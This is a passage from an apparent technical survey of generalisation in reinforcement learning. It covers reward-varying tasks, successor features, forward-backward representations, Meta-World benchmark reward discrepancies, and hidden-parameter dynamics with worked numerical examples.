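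Even under equal conditions, training still requires an assumption about the new tasks. The cautious reward suits a driver who expects sharper bends, and the local view suits a robot that needs only its immediate surroundings. The researchers chose both after earlier agents had failed on these benchmarks. Their results show that networks can succeed with the right assumption, but not that someone without knowledge of the test tasks would have chosen it. To test this, an experimenter would have to fix the reward, the inputs and the other training choices before seeing any test scores, and then count every training run, including the failures.

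## Tasks with changed rewards

In a pure test of changed rewards, the training and test tasks differ only in their reward function. For example, when a self-driving car picks up a new passenger, the destination changes but the roads and brakes stay the same. Kirk and colleagues use such a car to illustrate a context that controls the reward. Zhu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that tasks can also differ only in reward in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to reach whatever goal it is given.

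A change of reward can be invisible to the agent. An agent can see the layout of a new level, and it can detect that a car is heavier the first time it brakes. But if the reward is for collecting a gem instead of a coin, the first observation may be exactly the same. An agent behaves identically in two games if its inputs are identical, so it must either receive some description of the new reward as input or discover the reward by collecting objects.

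A new target does not always mean a new reward function. If the experimenter moves the coin and the agent still gets 10 points for reaching it, the reward function is the same and only the layout has changed. Some experiments, such as those with a simulated robot called Ant, change the reward and the dynamics together, which makes it harder to identify the cause of a failure.

### The principle of unchanged optimality

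Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, proposed that for every generalisation benchmark there should be a single policy that is optimal on all the training and test tasks.

Supervised learning normally meets this condition. Flipping or brightening a picture of a dog doesn't change its label, so one classifier can label every version correctly. Irpan and Song give two similar cases in reinforcement learning. CoinRun's random textures change the picture but not the best action. In a MuJoCo task where the seed affects only the robot's starting position, a policy that is best from every position is also best for every seed.

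The principle fails when gravity varies between tasks and the agent cannot observe it. In many MuJoCo tasks, the robot's input contains only the positions and velocities of its joints. The best action for the same input differs between weak and strong gravity, so a network that reacts only to the current input cannot act optimally in both.

It also fails when the reward is hidden. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, five steps from each end. Only one end gives a point, but both look the same and are equally likely to give it. The episode stops when the agent collects the point. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a point that takes five steps to reach is worth $0.9^5 = 0.59$.

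| Agent | Left end pays | Right end pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which end pays | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Always goes left | 0.59 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Tries left, then right | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

The third agent needs 15 steps to reach the right end, so the point is worth only $0.9^{15} = 0.21$ when it gets there.

Irpan and Song mainly worry that the best policy for the training tasks stops being the policy anyone wants. Suppose every corridor has its own wallpaper. An agent that trains in a few corridors can memorise which end goes with each wallpaper and earn 0.59. In a corridor with new wallpaper that memory is useless, and an agent that has learned only to walk to one end averages 0.30. The benchmark then rewards memorisation, as Irpan and Song warn. An agent can still memorise levels when the principle is met, because the principle guarantees only that some policy is best on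 both the training tasks and the new ones.

### Policies with memory

Irpan and Song suggest repairing a benchmark that breaks the principle by adding the hidden parameter to the observation, giving the policy a record of recent steps, or using a recurrent network that can infer the parameter. In the corridor, adding the parameter to the observation fully restores the principle. Memory helps but does not restore it, because the agent has no record of earlier steps when it takes its first one.

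An uninformed agent can do no better than try one end and then the other. It needs at least five steps to reach the first end and at least 15 to reach the second. This policy is not optimal on both tasks, because when the reward is at the second end it earns 0.21, while an informed agent earns 0.59. Read literally, the principle therefore excludes any test in which having to find out the reward lowers what the agent earns. That is too strict, because searching for an unknown reward is a skill worth testing.

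Irpan and Song accept that a policy with the best average return exists even when the parameter is hidden, and that it may be good enough in practice. A benchmark could be useful under a weaker condition, that the experimenter knows at least roughly the best average score an agent with the same information can achieve. In the corridor that score is 0.40. Comparing the agent with 0.59 would suggest that poor learning had lost it a third of the available return.

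The generalisation gap also needs careful interpretation. An agent that remembers its training corridors and searches new ones would score 0.59 in training and 0.40 in testing, a gap of 0.19, even though no policy could do better on either set.

Searching lowers the agent's average less if it keeps its memory over several episodes in the same corridor. It then has to search only once, and its average over ten episodes is 0.57. This is test-time adaptation, so the evaluation is no longer zero-shot.

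### Ways of telling an agent its reward

The same change of reward can test quite different abilities, depending on what the agent receives.

| What the agent receives | Example | What the test mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, in its observation | The coordinates of a target for a robot arm | Whether its skills extend to new goals of a familiar kind |
| A vector of reward weights | The points for each type of object | Whether it can act well on a new mix of known quantities |
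| An instruction in language | "Pick up the blue key" | Understanding the instruction and carrying it out |
| Sampled rewards | 10,000 states with the reward for each | Inferring the reward from data and acting on it, without a search |
| Only the rewards it collects | The corridor, for an agent with memory | Searching, remembering and then using what it found |
| Nothing | The corridor, for an agent that cannot detect the reward | How good a single compromise is on average |

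Seven of the environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues give the agent language instructions, and all seven vary the reward. Language suits this kind of variation because a sentence can describe a goal that no training task had. A failure on such a task is ambiguous, however, because the agent may have misread the instruction or may lack the skill to carry it out.

A task number is much less informative. An agent trained on tasks 1 to 10 learns nothing about a new task from the label "11", so task numbers are useful only when the agent meets the same tasks again.

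### Successor features

An agent that knows its new reward still has to choose actions that suit it. Suppose it has learned one policy for reaching the left end of the corridor and another for reaching the right end. If the ends now give rewards of 0.3 and 1 point, it should not have to train again. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) developed a four-part method for reusing old policies in this way.

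1. Describe the reward as features times weights. At each step, a vector $\phi_t$ records the things that might matter, and a vector $w$ says how much each is worth:

$$r_t = \phi_t^\top w$$

In the corridor, $\phi_t$ has two entries, one for a first arrival at the left end and one for a first arrival at the right. The new reward is $w = (0.3, 1)$.

2. For each old policy $\pi$, learn the successor features, which are the discounted totals of the features that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$:

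$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi_t \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

From the middle, the policy that goes left has successor features $(0.59, 0)$ and the policy that goes right has $(0, 0.59)$.

3. Work out what each old policy would earn under the new reward. The weights are the same at every step, so they can come outside the sum:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top w$$

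Going left is now worth 0.18 and going right 0.59. The agent gets both numbers by multiplication, without taking a step.

4. In every state, choose the action with the highest value under any of the old policies:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

Barreto and colleagues call the last part generalised policy improvement. The agent chooses among the old policies at every step rather than once per episode, so it can do better than any of them. If each end gives a reward of 1 and the episode continues until the agent has collected both, each old policy collects only one reward, for a return of 0.59. The combined policy first goes to one end. The old policy for that end would then collect nothing more, so the agent follows the other policy to the second reward. Its return is $0.59 + 0.21 = 0.80$, the best possible.

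The experimenter can supply $w$ directly, or the agent can estimate it from observed features and rewards by ordinary regression. An agent in the corridor with a hidden reward would still have to visit an end first, since successor features don't help it find a reward it hasn't yet observed.

### What the guarantees are worth

Barreto and colleagues proved two results. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the estimated values of the old policies. The new policy then does at least as well as the best old one in every state, apart from a penalty for these errors:

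$$Q^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The second result assumes that each old policy is optimal for its own weights $w_i$. It limits how far the new policy can fall below the optimal value $Q^*$ for the new reward:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_i \lVert w - w_i\rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest norm of a feature vector. The loss must be small if the new task's weights are close enough to those of a task the agent has already solved.

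The new weights may have to be very close to old ones for the theorem to guarantee good transfer. In the corridor, $\phi_{\max}$ is 1, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor in front is 20. If the new weights differ from the nearest old ones by 0.1, the theorem allows a loss of 2 points, which is more than the corridor contains. The theorem therefore explains why similar rewards should transfer well, but it would rarely predict an actual score.

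### Navigation and a robot arm

In the first experiment, an agent moved through four rooms towards a goal region and could pick up three classes of object on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the team drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, for 250 tasks in all. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies. That method earned about twice as much as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. The advantage held even when the agent learned its features from data on the first 20 tasks. All the agents kept learning during each task, so these scores reflect both transfer from earlier tasks and learning on the current one.

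The second experiment was closer to a zero-shot evaluation. A simulated two-jointed arm had to reach one of 12 targets, and the agents trained on only four. As the agent with successor features practised one target, its performance improved on the others too, including the eight test targets.

The agent's features were the negative distances to all 12 targets. The rewards for the eight test targets were therefore among these features, and the agent learned to predict them while training on the other four. The tests did require it to reach places it had never trained to reach, but they included no reward outside its features. A weighted sum of those features could not generally have matched the reward for a thirteenth target exactly.

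The method also requires fixed dynamics, because successor features summarise where a policy leads in one particular environment. Suppose the right side of the corridor grows from five steps to eight, and the rewards are 0.8 at the left end and 1 at the right. The stored features still give a value of 0.59 for going right and 0.47 for going left, so the agent goes right. But the true value of going right has fallen to 0.43, so going left would have been better. Barreto and colleagues note that a change in dynamics requires relearning the successor features, while a change in reward requires only new weights.

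### Forward-backward representations

Successor features also depend on a good choice of features, and an obvious choice can fail. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, give the example of a maze with the agent's coordinates $x$ and $y$ as features. A weighted sum of the two can reward going further in some direction but not stopping at a particular spot. But on a circular track, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle are enough to specify any destination, however many positions the track has.

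Forward-backward representations avoid the need to choose features by hand. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced them for an agent that explores a world without any rewards and receives a reward function only afterwards. The starting point is the successor measure $M^{\pi}(s,a,s')$, the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. With this measure, the value of any reward that depends on the state is a simple sum:

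$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

A complete table of visits for every policy would be far too large, so the method compresses it:

1. Label a family of policies by a vector $z$ with $d$ numbers.
2. Train two networks, $F$ and $B$, whose outputs also have $d$ numbers, so that

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data in state $s'$. The forward network $F$ describes where the agent will go, and the backward network $B$ describes how the agent can reach a state.

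3. Let policy $\pi_z$ choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.
4. When a reward function $r$ arrives, average $B$ over the data, weighted by the reward, and follow the policy with that label:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)B(s)\big]$$

Substituting the second step into the formula for the value shows that, under reward $r$, the value of policy $\pi_{z_r}$ is $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, which is the quantity the policy maximises in the third step. The policy is therefore optimal, because in every state it takes the best action according to its own values. To reach a known goal, the agent can use the goal's vector, $z = B(\text{goal})$. To avoid forbidden states, it can subtract multiples of their vectors from $z$.

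### How many rewards one representation can cover

According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, forward-backward representations can in theory represent any reward function, provided their dimension $d$ is large enough. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, so a robot with continuous joint angles would need infinitely many. With any fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

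Touati and Ollivier had already acknowledged that compression loses information and that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. Their remedy is to use prior knowledge. If rewards will depend only on the agent's position, $B$ can take the position alone as input, and the representation then has to cover only those rewards. This works well if the guess about future rewards is right, so the method again depends on some knowledge of the test tasks.

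Training is a second difficulty, because the policies depend on $F$ while $F$ has to predict where those policies lead. Zheng and colleagues trained the method for 100,000 steps on a problem with three states and three actions, and it did not settle on the correct answer. They then removed the circularity by learning the visits of the fixed policy that had collected the data, and improving on that policy once for each new reward. This version converged on the same problem.

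On larger control problems, the simpler version had a higher mean score than the original in eight of ten domains, though several differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The average score over four tasks rose from 246 to 645 for a four-legged robot but fell from 400 to 379 for a two-legged walker. A single policy improvement may not be enough when the data come from a policy far from the best one for the new reward.

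### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers call this approach "zero-shot reinforcement learning". Touati and colleagues define it as learning from data without rewards and then, when given a reward function, immediately producing a good policy without further training or planning. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling (2026)* describes successor features and forward-backward representations as the state of the art in zero-shot RL.

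Touati and colleagues tested 11 methods on 13 tasks in four environments. One task was to reach 20 goals in a maze, and the other 12 were split equally between a walker, a "cheetah" and a four-legged robot, with tasks such as standing, running or jumping. The dynamics of each environment stayed the same across tasks. Forward-backward representations averaged 81% of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm trained separately on each task using the same data with the rewards included, and reached 85% with the most favourable dataset. The best version of successor features averaged 74%.

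The 81% figure indicates how much performance suffers when the agent does not know the reward in advance. The evaluation was not zero-shot in the usual sense, because in every environment except the maze, the agent received 10,000 sampled states with their rewards before scoring. This is test-time adaptation, even though no network weights changed. Touati and colleagues call such cases "few-shot, zero-planning" and reserve "truly zero-shot" for a reward supplied as an explicit function.

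The high score also gives no evidence of how the agents would perform on new levels or with new robots, because they had explored the test environments in training. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call zero-shot reinforcement learning unsuited "by design" to zero-shot generalisation as researchers typically define it.

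### New goal positions and new kinds of task

In meta-learning, by contrast, the agent trains on many tasks with rewards so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. A recurrent agent such as RL² adapts through its memory. MAML instead learns starting weights that a small amount of further training can adapt to each task.

The most common tasks for such agents differ only in where the goal is. In Wind, for example, a point on a plane has to find an unmarked target while a hidden wind pushes it off course. Reaching a new target takes the same skill, so success shows that the agent can search and steer, but not that it can learn a different kind of task.

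*Meta-World (2019)* offers both kinds of variation. It has 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door, opening a drawer or picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Its main tests differ in what is new:

| Test | Training | Test tasks | Does the agent see the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML1 | One kind of task | New goal positions for the same kind | No |
| MT10 and MT50 | 10 or 50 kinds | The same kinds | Yes, with a label for the task |
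| ML10 and ML45 | 10 or 45 kinds | Five new kinds | No |

A good ML1 score is evidence that an agent generalises to new positions, and a good MT50 score shows that one network can learn many skills. Only ML10 and ML45 test agents on new kinds of task. Even these do not isolate the effect of changing the reward, because the objects change too. A drawer and a door move differently, so a failure may be due to the new object as much as to the new goal.

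*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found that many published comparisons on the Meta-World benchmark were unsound because the original training rewards had at some point been replaced without documentation. In the pick-and-place task, the old rewards reached about 1,200 per step, while the new ones reach at most 10. Both versions define success in the same way, but they differ in how hard the tasks are to learn. The next table gives success rates in per cent for three network designs, as published and as McLean and colleagues measured them.

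| Test and rewards | Soft Modularization | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MT10, old rewards | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, new rewards | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| MT50, old rewards | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| MT50, new rewards | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

In the published figures, MOORE scored 17 points higher than Soft Modularization on MT10 and 12 points higher on MT50. But the Soft Modularization figures closely match results obtained with the old rewards, while MOORE was trained with the new ones. When both used the new rewards, they performed about equally well.

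The choice of reward mattered less for meta-learning. On ML10 and ML45, McLean and colleagues found no statistical difference between MAML with either set of rewards and RL² with the new set. Each agent had ten episodes to adapt to a test task before it was scored, so these results are not zero-shot either.

### Combining the two approaches

Grigsby and colleagues used a small navigation problem called ColorGrid to show that meta-learning needs many training rewards and that zero-shot reinforcement learning needs fixed dynamics. Each grid cell gives a different hidden reward, and a hidden shuffle of the cell labels makes it hard to predict where a move will lead. Meta-learning did well on new tasks only after training on many rewards and many shuffles. Zero-shot agents, which trained without rewards, adapted to new rewards under a single shuffle but failed when their training data included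 several.

The problem of the uninformed agent in the corridor also affects ColorGrid scores. A score of 1 corresponds to an oracle that jumps straight to the best cell, so an agent that has to search cannot score 1 on its first attempt.

To overcome both weaknesses, the team combined the two approaches in a method called MetaBFM. One part of the network estimates the dynamics from recent experience. The policy then has two adjustable settings, which give it three main modes:

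- In reward-following mode, it behaves like an ordinary meta-learning agent that trained with rewards.
- In zero-shot mode, it estimates a vector $z$ from the rewards it has collected so far and follows the matching policy. It does not need a labelled dataset in advance.
- In exploration mode, it looks for states it has not yet visited.

In Wind, the team trained the agent with targets in three quarters of a circle and tested it on targets in the remaining quarter. Zero-shot mode did much better on these new targets than the meta-learning baseline and kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although training had covered only three episodes at a time.

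In one test, agents trained on 10,000 different bodies of a two-legged walker, with only one reward, for walking forward, and then had to control new bodies. MetaBFM walked about as well as the baseline in reward-following mode and noticeably worse in zero-shot mode. On three unfamiliar rewards, for walking backwards, crouching and walking in a crouch, the baseline failed to follow the new reward, while MetaBFM in zero-shot mode kept improving.

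On Meta-World, MetaBFM was nearly perfect on six ML1 tests, where only the goal positions are new. On ML45, it matched the baseline on the 45 training task types but failed on the five new types in both reward-following and zero-shot mode. A further test replaced the reward in all 50 environments with one for moving the gripper to a hidden point. Zero-shot mode improved steadily on this task, while the other two modes stayed near chance. The hidden points were chosen only from those the gripper had visited while exploring, so the agent had to reuse familiar movements rather than learn a new manipulation skill.

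The comparison also favours MetaBFM because the experimenters could choose its mode, and the better choice depended on whether the test reward resembled the training rewards. Someone who deployed the agent would need to know this beforehand or use episodes to find out. A fair overall score would require a rule for choosing the mode, set before the test, and would count any episodes used to make the choice.

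### Benchmarks that change only the reward

Kirk and colleagues found that all 20 surveyed environments that vary the reward also vary something else. They list Meta-World, for instance, as varying both the reward and the state. They called for new benchmarks of reward variation, partly because future systems will probably have to handle several related tasks.

Some experiments change only the reward, such as the robot-arm test of Barreto and colleagues and the walking, running and jumping tasks of Touati and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues still used tasks like those of Touati and colleagues in 2026. But such suites usually have only four or five hand-written rewards per environment, and none are used for training. Researchers therefore cannot use them to measure how many training rewards an agent needs before it can handle new ones, as they can with training levels in Procgen.

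ColorGrid has 10,000 reward grids for training and another 10,000 for testing, all from the same distribution, and the experimenter can change only the reward, keeping the shuffle fixed. However, it is a deliberately simple diagnostic problem, with at most 81 cells in the reported experiments. A benchmark with the same control over rewards but tasks as varied as Meta-World's would show whether ColorGrid's results carry over to harder skills.

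## Tasks with hidden changes in dynamics

Tests of hidden dynamics hide factors such as the weight of a robot's load or the grip of the floor from the agent, because a working robot seldom has sensors for them. An experimenter can often tell the agent a new goal, by contrast. An agent can do well on these tests by inferring the factor from how its body responds, or by behaving in a way that succeeds whatever the factor's value. The test score alone does not show which of these abilities the agent has.

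### Hidden-parameter MDPs

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, defined this kind of task family. Their examples include swinging bats of different lengths and driving unfamiliar cars. The states, actions and reward function are the same in every task, but the transition function depends on a list of numbers $\eta$ that the agent cannot observe:

$$T(s' \mid s, a; \eta), \qquad \eta \sim P(\eta)$$

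Like other contexts, $\eta$ stays fixed throughout a task, and the agent knows when a new task begins. This makes the problem easier than a general partially observable MDP, because old observations stay as informative about $\eta$ as new ones.

In *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020) let $\eta$ determine the reward function as well. One of their examples is a robot arm with an unknown payload and an unknown delivery point.

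Researchers now use the original name more loosely. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) applies it to a family of tasks whose hidden parameter affects the reward as well as the dynamics, and may change during an episode.

### Weighing a cart by pushing it

Suppose an agent controls a cart of unknown mass $m$ on a frictionless track. A force $F$ applied for a short time $\Delta t$ changes the cart's velocity by

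$$\Delta v = \frac{F\,\Delta t}{m}$$

A push of 10 newtons for 0.1 seconds adds 0.5 metres per second to the velocity of a 2 kg cart and 0.4 to that of a 2.5 kg cart. If the agent can measure velocity perfectly, it can work out the mass from one push.

The agent needs more pushes if its measurements are noisy. Suppose each measured change in velocity has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, and the cart is equally likely to have either mass. An agent that picks the mass closer to its measurement is wrong 31% of the time after one push. Averaging 16 pushes cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, and the agent is then wrong only 2% of the time. A single push four times as hard would be equally accurate, so how quickly the agent can identify the mass depends on which actions it takes.

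The agent may not need the mass at all. Suppose it has to bring the cart to rest at a target, and it uses the rule

$$F = -kx - bv$$

where $x$ is the cart's distance past the target and $v$ its velocity. The first term pulls the cart towards the target like a spring, and the second slows it down. If $k$ and $b$ are positive, the cart eventually comes to rest at the target whatever its mass. The table shows what happens with $k = 4$ when the cart starts at rest. Arrival means that the cart stays within 2% of its starting distance from the target.

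| Damping | 1 kg cart | 4 kg cart |
|---|---|---|
| $b = 4$ | Arrives in 2.9 seconds without overshooting | Overshoots by 16% of the starting distance, then settles |
| $b = 8$ | Arrives in 7.4 seconds without overshooting | Arrives in 5.8 seconds without overshooting |

If the score counts only arrivals, an agent can get full marks on both carts with either setting, without inferring the mass. If there is a wall just behind the target, strong damping is the safe choice, but it makes the light cart take more than twice as long. An agent that inferred the mass could use $b = 4$ for the light cart and $b = 8$ for the heavy one. Inference therefore improves the score only if the best action depends on the mass and the score reflects the difference.

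Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the mass and length of the pole in CartPole and noted that the best policy was always to move the cart towards the side where the pole is falling. They therefore used CartPole only to test predictions of the pole's motion, which did depend on its mass and length. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, a policy learned with one pair of link masses generally did badly with another.

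For Acrobot, they learned a model of the dynamics from eight pairs of masses. The model describes each task by a few weights, and the agent estimated only those weights for a new arm. The agent was close to its best performance by the second episode and nearly optimal by the fifth, while an agent that started from an average model took 15 episodes. Only half of the 16 test pairs were new, because the other eight were the training pairs.

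### Inferring dynamics and reward together

Perez and colleagues replaced this model with neural networks, which can handle more complicated robots. Their method works as follows:

1. Describe each task by a short list of numbers $z$, called latent variables. One set of networks predicts the next state from the current state, the action and $z$. Another predicts the reward. The numbers in $z$ stand in for $\eta$, but they need not match physical quantities such as mass.
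2. Give each training task a probability distribution $q(z)$, which represents what the agent believes about that task. Fit the networks and these distributions together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z) + \log p(r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, z)\right] - \text{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The sum is larger when the networks predict the data well. The last term penalises differences between $q$ and a standard starting belief $p(z)$, so $q$ moves away from $p(z)$ only when this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The whole expression is called a variational bound because it never exceeds the log-probability of the data under the model.

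3. At test time, keep the networks fixed, reset $q$ to the starting belief and adjust only $q$. In the robot experiments, the agent did this every 10 steps, using the data it had collected from the test task.
4. Choose actions by planning. The agent draws 512 possible action sequences, predicts the return of each with values of $z$ drawn from $q$, and draws new sequences close to the best 10%. After several rounds it carries out the first action of its plan, and then plans again from the new state.

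The agent adapts at test time by updating $q$, but it gets no practice before its first episode, so that episode is still close to a zero-shot evaluation.

Perez and colleagues tried a joint version, in which one list $z$ covers both dynamics and reward, and a structured version, which has a separate list for each. The structured version should need fewer training tasks. For example, three factors with ten settings each form 1,000 combinations, but an agent that learns each factor separately needs to learn only 30 settings.

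### The ant with a crippled leg

The main experiment used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. In each task, one leg ignores the agent's commands, and the reward is proportional to the robot's speed in one of eight compass directions. The agent observes neither the broken leg nor the direction. Perez and colleagues held out one direction, which left seven directions and four legs, or 28 tasks. They trained on 12 of these, which between them included every leg and all seven directions, and ran two tests:

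- "Weak" generalisation used five of the remaining 16 combinations. This is combinatorial interpolation, because the agent had met each leg and each direction, but not together.
- "Strong" generalisation used the held-out direction, again with a crippled leg.

They compared their agents with four others. The Generalist used the same kind of networks without latent variables, and the Specialist trained on each task separately. PEARL, a meta-learning algorithm, infers a latent description of the task but learns a policy directly instead of a model. It trained on the same 12 tasks with up to about 15 times as much data, while PEARL-40 trained on 40 tasks.

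The agents with latent variables learned faster than the Specialist, so experience on one task helped with others. The Generalist did worse than the Specialist. Both the joint and structured versions beat PEARL and PEARL-40 on the unseen combinations, with no difference between the two. They also beat the baselines on the held-out direction, where the structured version did best. PEARL did slightly better on that direction with 12 training tasks than with 40. Perez and colleagues suggest that the additional tasks biased the policy against directions outside the training set.

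The comparison with PEARL is somewhat uneven. PEARL is designed to have one or two episodes of practice, and Perez and colleagues tuned their own method for the first three episodes but did not tune PEARL for the first.

The "strong" test also gives little evidence about generalisation to unseen dynamics, because the held-out factor is the direction, which changes the reward, and every crippled leg appeared in training. Even the new direction is close to the old ones, since it lies midway between two training directions. For example, the robot's speed towards the north-east is its speed north plus its speed east, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. To test unseen dynamics, the experimenter would have to train on three crippled legs and test on the fourth.

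The Generalist's failure also does not show that an agent has to identify the broken leg. The Generalist did not know which direction to walk either, and it could not walk in opposite directions at once. A Generalist that knew the direction but not the leg would have been a better control.

### Showing agents the hidden factor

A direct way to measure the value of inferring a hidden factor is to give the factor to one agent and withhold it from another. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) presents CARL, a benchmark library for such experiments that adds adjustable factors to existing control problems and games. Of its 145 factors, 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward.

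Benjamins and colleagues proved that, for policies without memory, the principle of unchanged optimality fails between two contexts only if the agent can reach some state in both where they require different actions. To measure how much a policy loses in practice, they defined the optimality gap:

$$\text{OG} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[J_c(\pi^*_c) - J_c(\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi^*_c$ is the best policy for context $c$ alone. It is usually unknown, so they trained a specialist agent on each context as a substitute.

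The first experiment measured how much each factor mattered. An agent trained on the standard version of Pendulum was tested with one factor at a time changed to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its usual value. The agent did about equally well whatever the range of starting angles or speeds. It was much more sensitive to changes in gravity, the pendulum's length or maximum speed, and the simulator's time step. A good score after a change in starting angle would therefore not be evidence of inference or of special training for robustness.

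On CartPole, one general agent, trained on 64 pole lengths without being told the length, scored at least 30 points lower on average than 64 specialists and finished about 40% fewer episodes. This seems to conflict with the observation that the best CartPole policy does not depend on the pole. The new experiment used a wider range of lengths, which may explain part of the difference. But the general agent may also have had trouble learning from so many poles at once, even if a single policy could have handled them all. A gap between general and specialist agents shows that there is room for improvement, but it does not show that missing information is the cause.

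Showing the agent the context had mixed effects:

- On a two-legged walker moving through air or fluid of varying viscosity, agents that observed the viscosity learned faster and reached a higher final score. Agents without it failed more often in testing.
- On Pendulum with varying length, there was no meaningful difference in mean performance. Informed agents did better at some unseen lengths, and blind agents did far better at others.
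- On CartPole with varying pole length and varying time between actions, informed agents handled more of the long delays. When the team varied pole length and gravity instead, blind agents did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of length and gravity cancel out, so the agent can manage without them.

In the CartPole tests, neither kind of agent was reliable on unseen combinations. Other agents can outperform one that is given the true context, because the extra input can make learning harder.

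### When the current state gives the factor away

An agent without memory may still be able to work out the hidden factor from its current observation. If every episode begins with the same push on a cart at rest, the cart's velocity just afterwards reveals its mass. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (October 2026), Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues measured how often this makes it unnecessary to infer the factor from past steps.

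Their criterion is predictive headroom, the amount by which knowing the hidden factor would improve the best possible prediction of the next state:

$$I(\eta; s' \mid s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{(\eta, s, a) \sim d}\Big[\text{KL}\big(T(\cdot \mid s, a; \eta)\,\|\,\bar{T}_d(\cdot \mid s, a)\big)\Big]$$

The distribution $d$ describes the situations in the collected data. The best prediction without the factor, $\bar{T}_d$, averages over the factor's possible values, weighted by how likely each is in the given state. The unit is the nat, and learning how a fair coin landed gives 0.69 nats of information.

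Headroom can be low for two reasons. The factor may hardly affect what happens next in the situations the agent visits, or the current state may already show what the factor is. To separate these, Smirnov and colleagues calculated two further quantities that ignore any evidence in the state. "Fixed situations" weights the possible situations evenly, and "visited situations" weights them by how often the agent enters them. They used three environments:

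- Wind is a small grid in which a hidden wind may push the agent one cell in a fixed direction after each move. Walls block the push.
- Resistance is the same grid without wind, but each action fails with a hidden probability of up to 0.9.
- Attractor is a moving point that one of four hidden corners pulls towards itself. The agent observes its own position and velocity.

They collected 5,000 episodes in each setting with random actions. The table gives the results in nats.

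| Environment | Fixed situations | Visited situations | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

All three have low headroom. In Resistance, even the first figure is low, because the failure probability changes the prediction only slightly. In Wind, the factor matters a lot, but the agent drifts to the downwind side of the grid, where its position is a clue to the wind and the wall often blocks the next push. In Attractor, the agent's position and velocity provide growing evidence of which corner is pulling.

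The team confirmed that the state carried this evidence by resetting the state during episodes without changing the hidden factor. Moving the Wind agent to a random cell every 10 steps raised the headroom from 0.078 to 0.411, and moving it every two steps raised the headroom to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting only the position every 10 steps raised the headroom from 0.112 to 0.143, but resetting the velocity too raised it to 0.473, so most of the evidence was in the velocity. The resets also changed which situations the agent visited, which may explain part of the increase.

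The study trained no policies, and a skilled agent would visit different states than a random one. Headroom also measures prediction instead of control. The cart's next velocity depends on its mass, so headroom can be high, yet the spring-and-damper rule brings the cart to the target without using the mass. In Resistance, the best response to a failed move is to try again, whatever the failure rate. Headroom can show that a context estimator would add little to predictions on a benchmark, but a high value does not show that a good score requires inferring the hidden dynamics.

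### Inferred and true values outside the training range

Some recent agents, such as DreamerV3, learn a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, and practise inside it. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) added a separate context estimator to DreamerV3. The estimator reads a short stretch of recent observations and actions and learns by predicting the next observation. They compared this agent with an ordinary DreamerV3 trained on the same range of contexts, and with two versions that received the true context.

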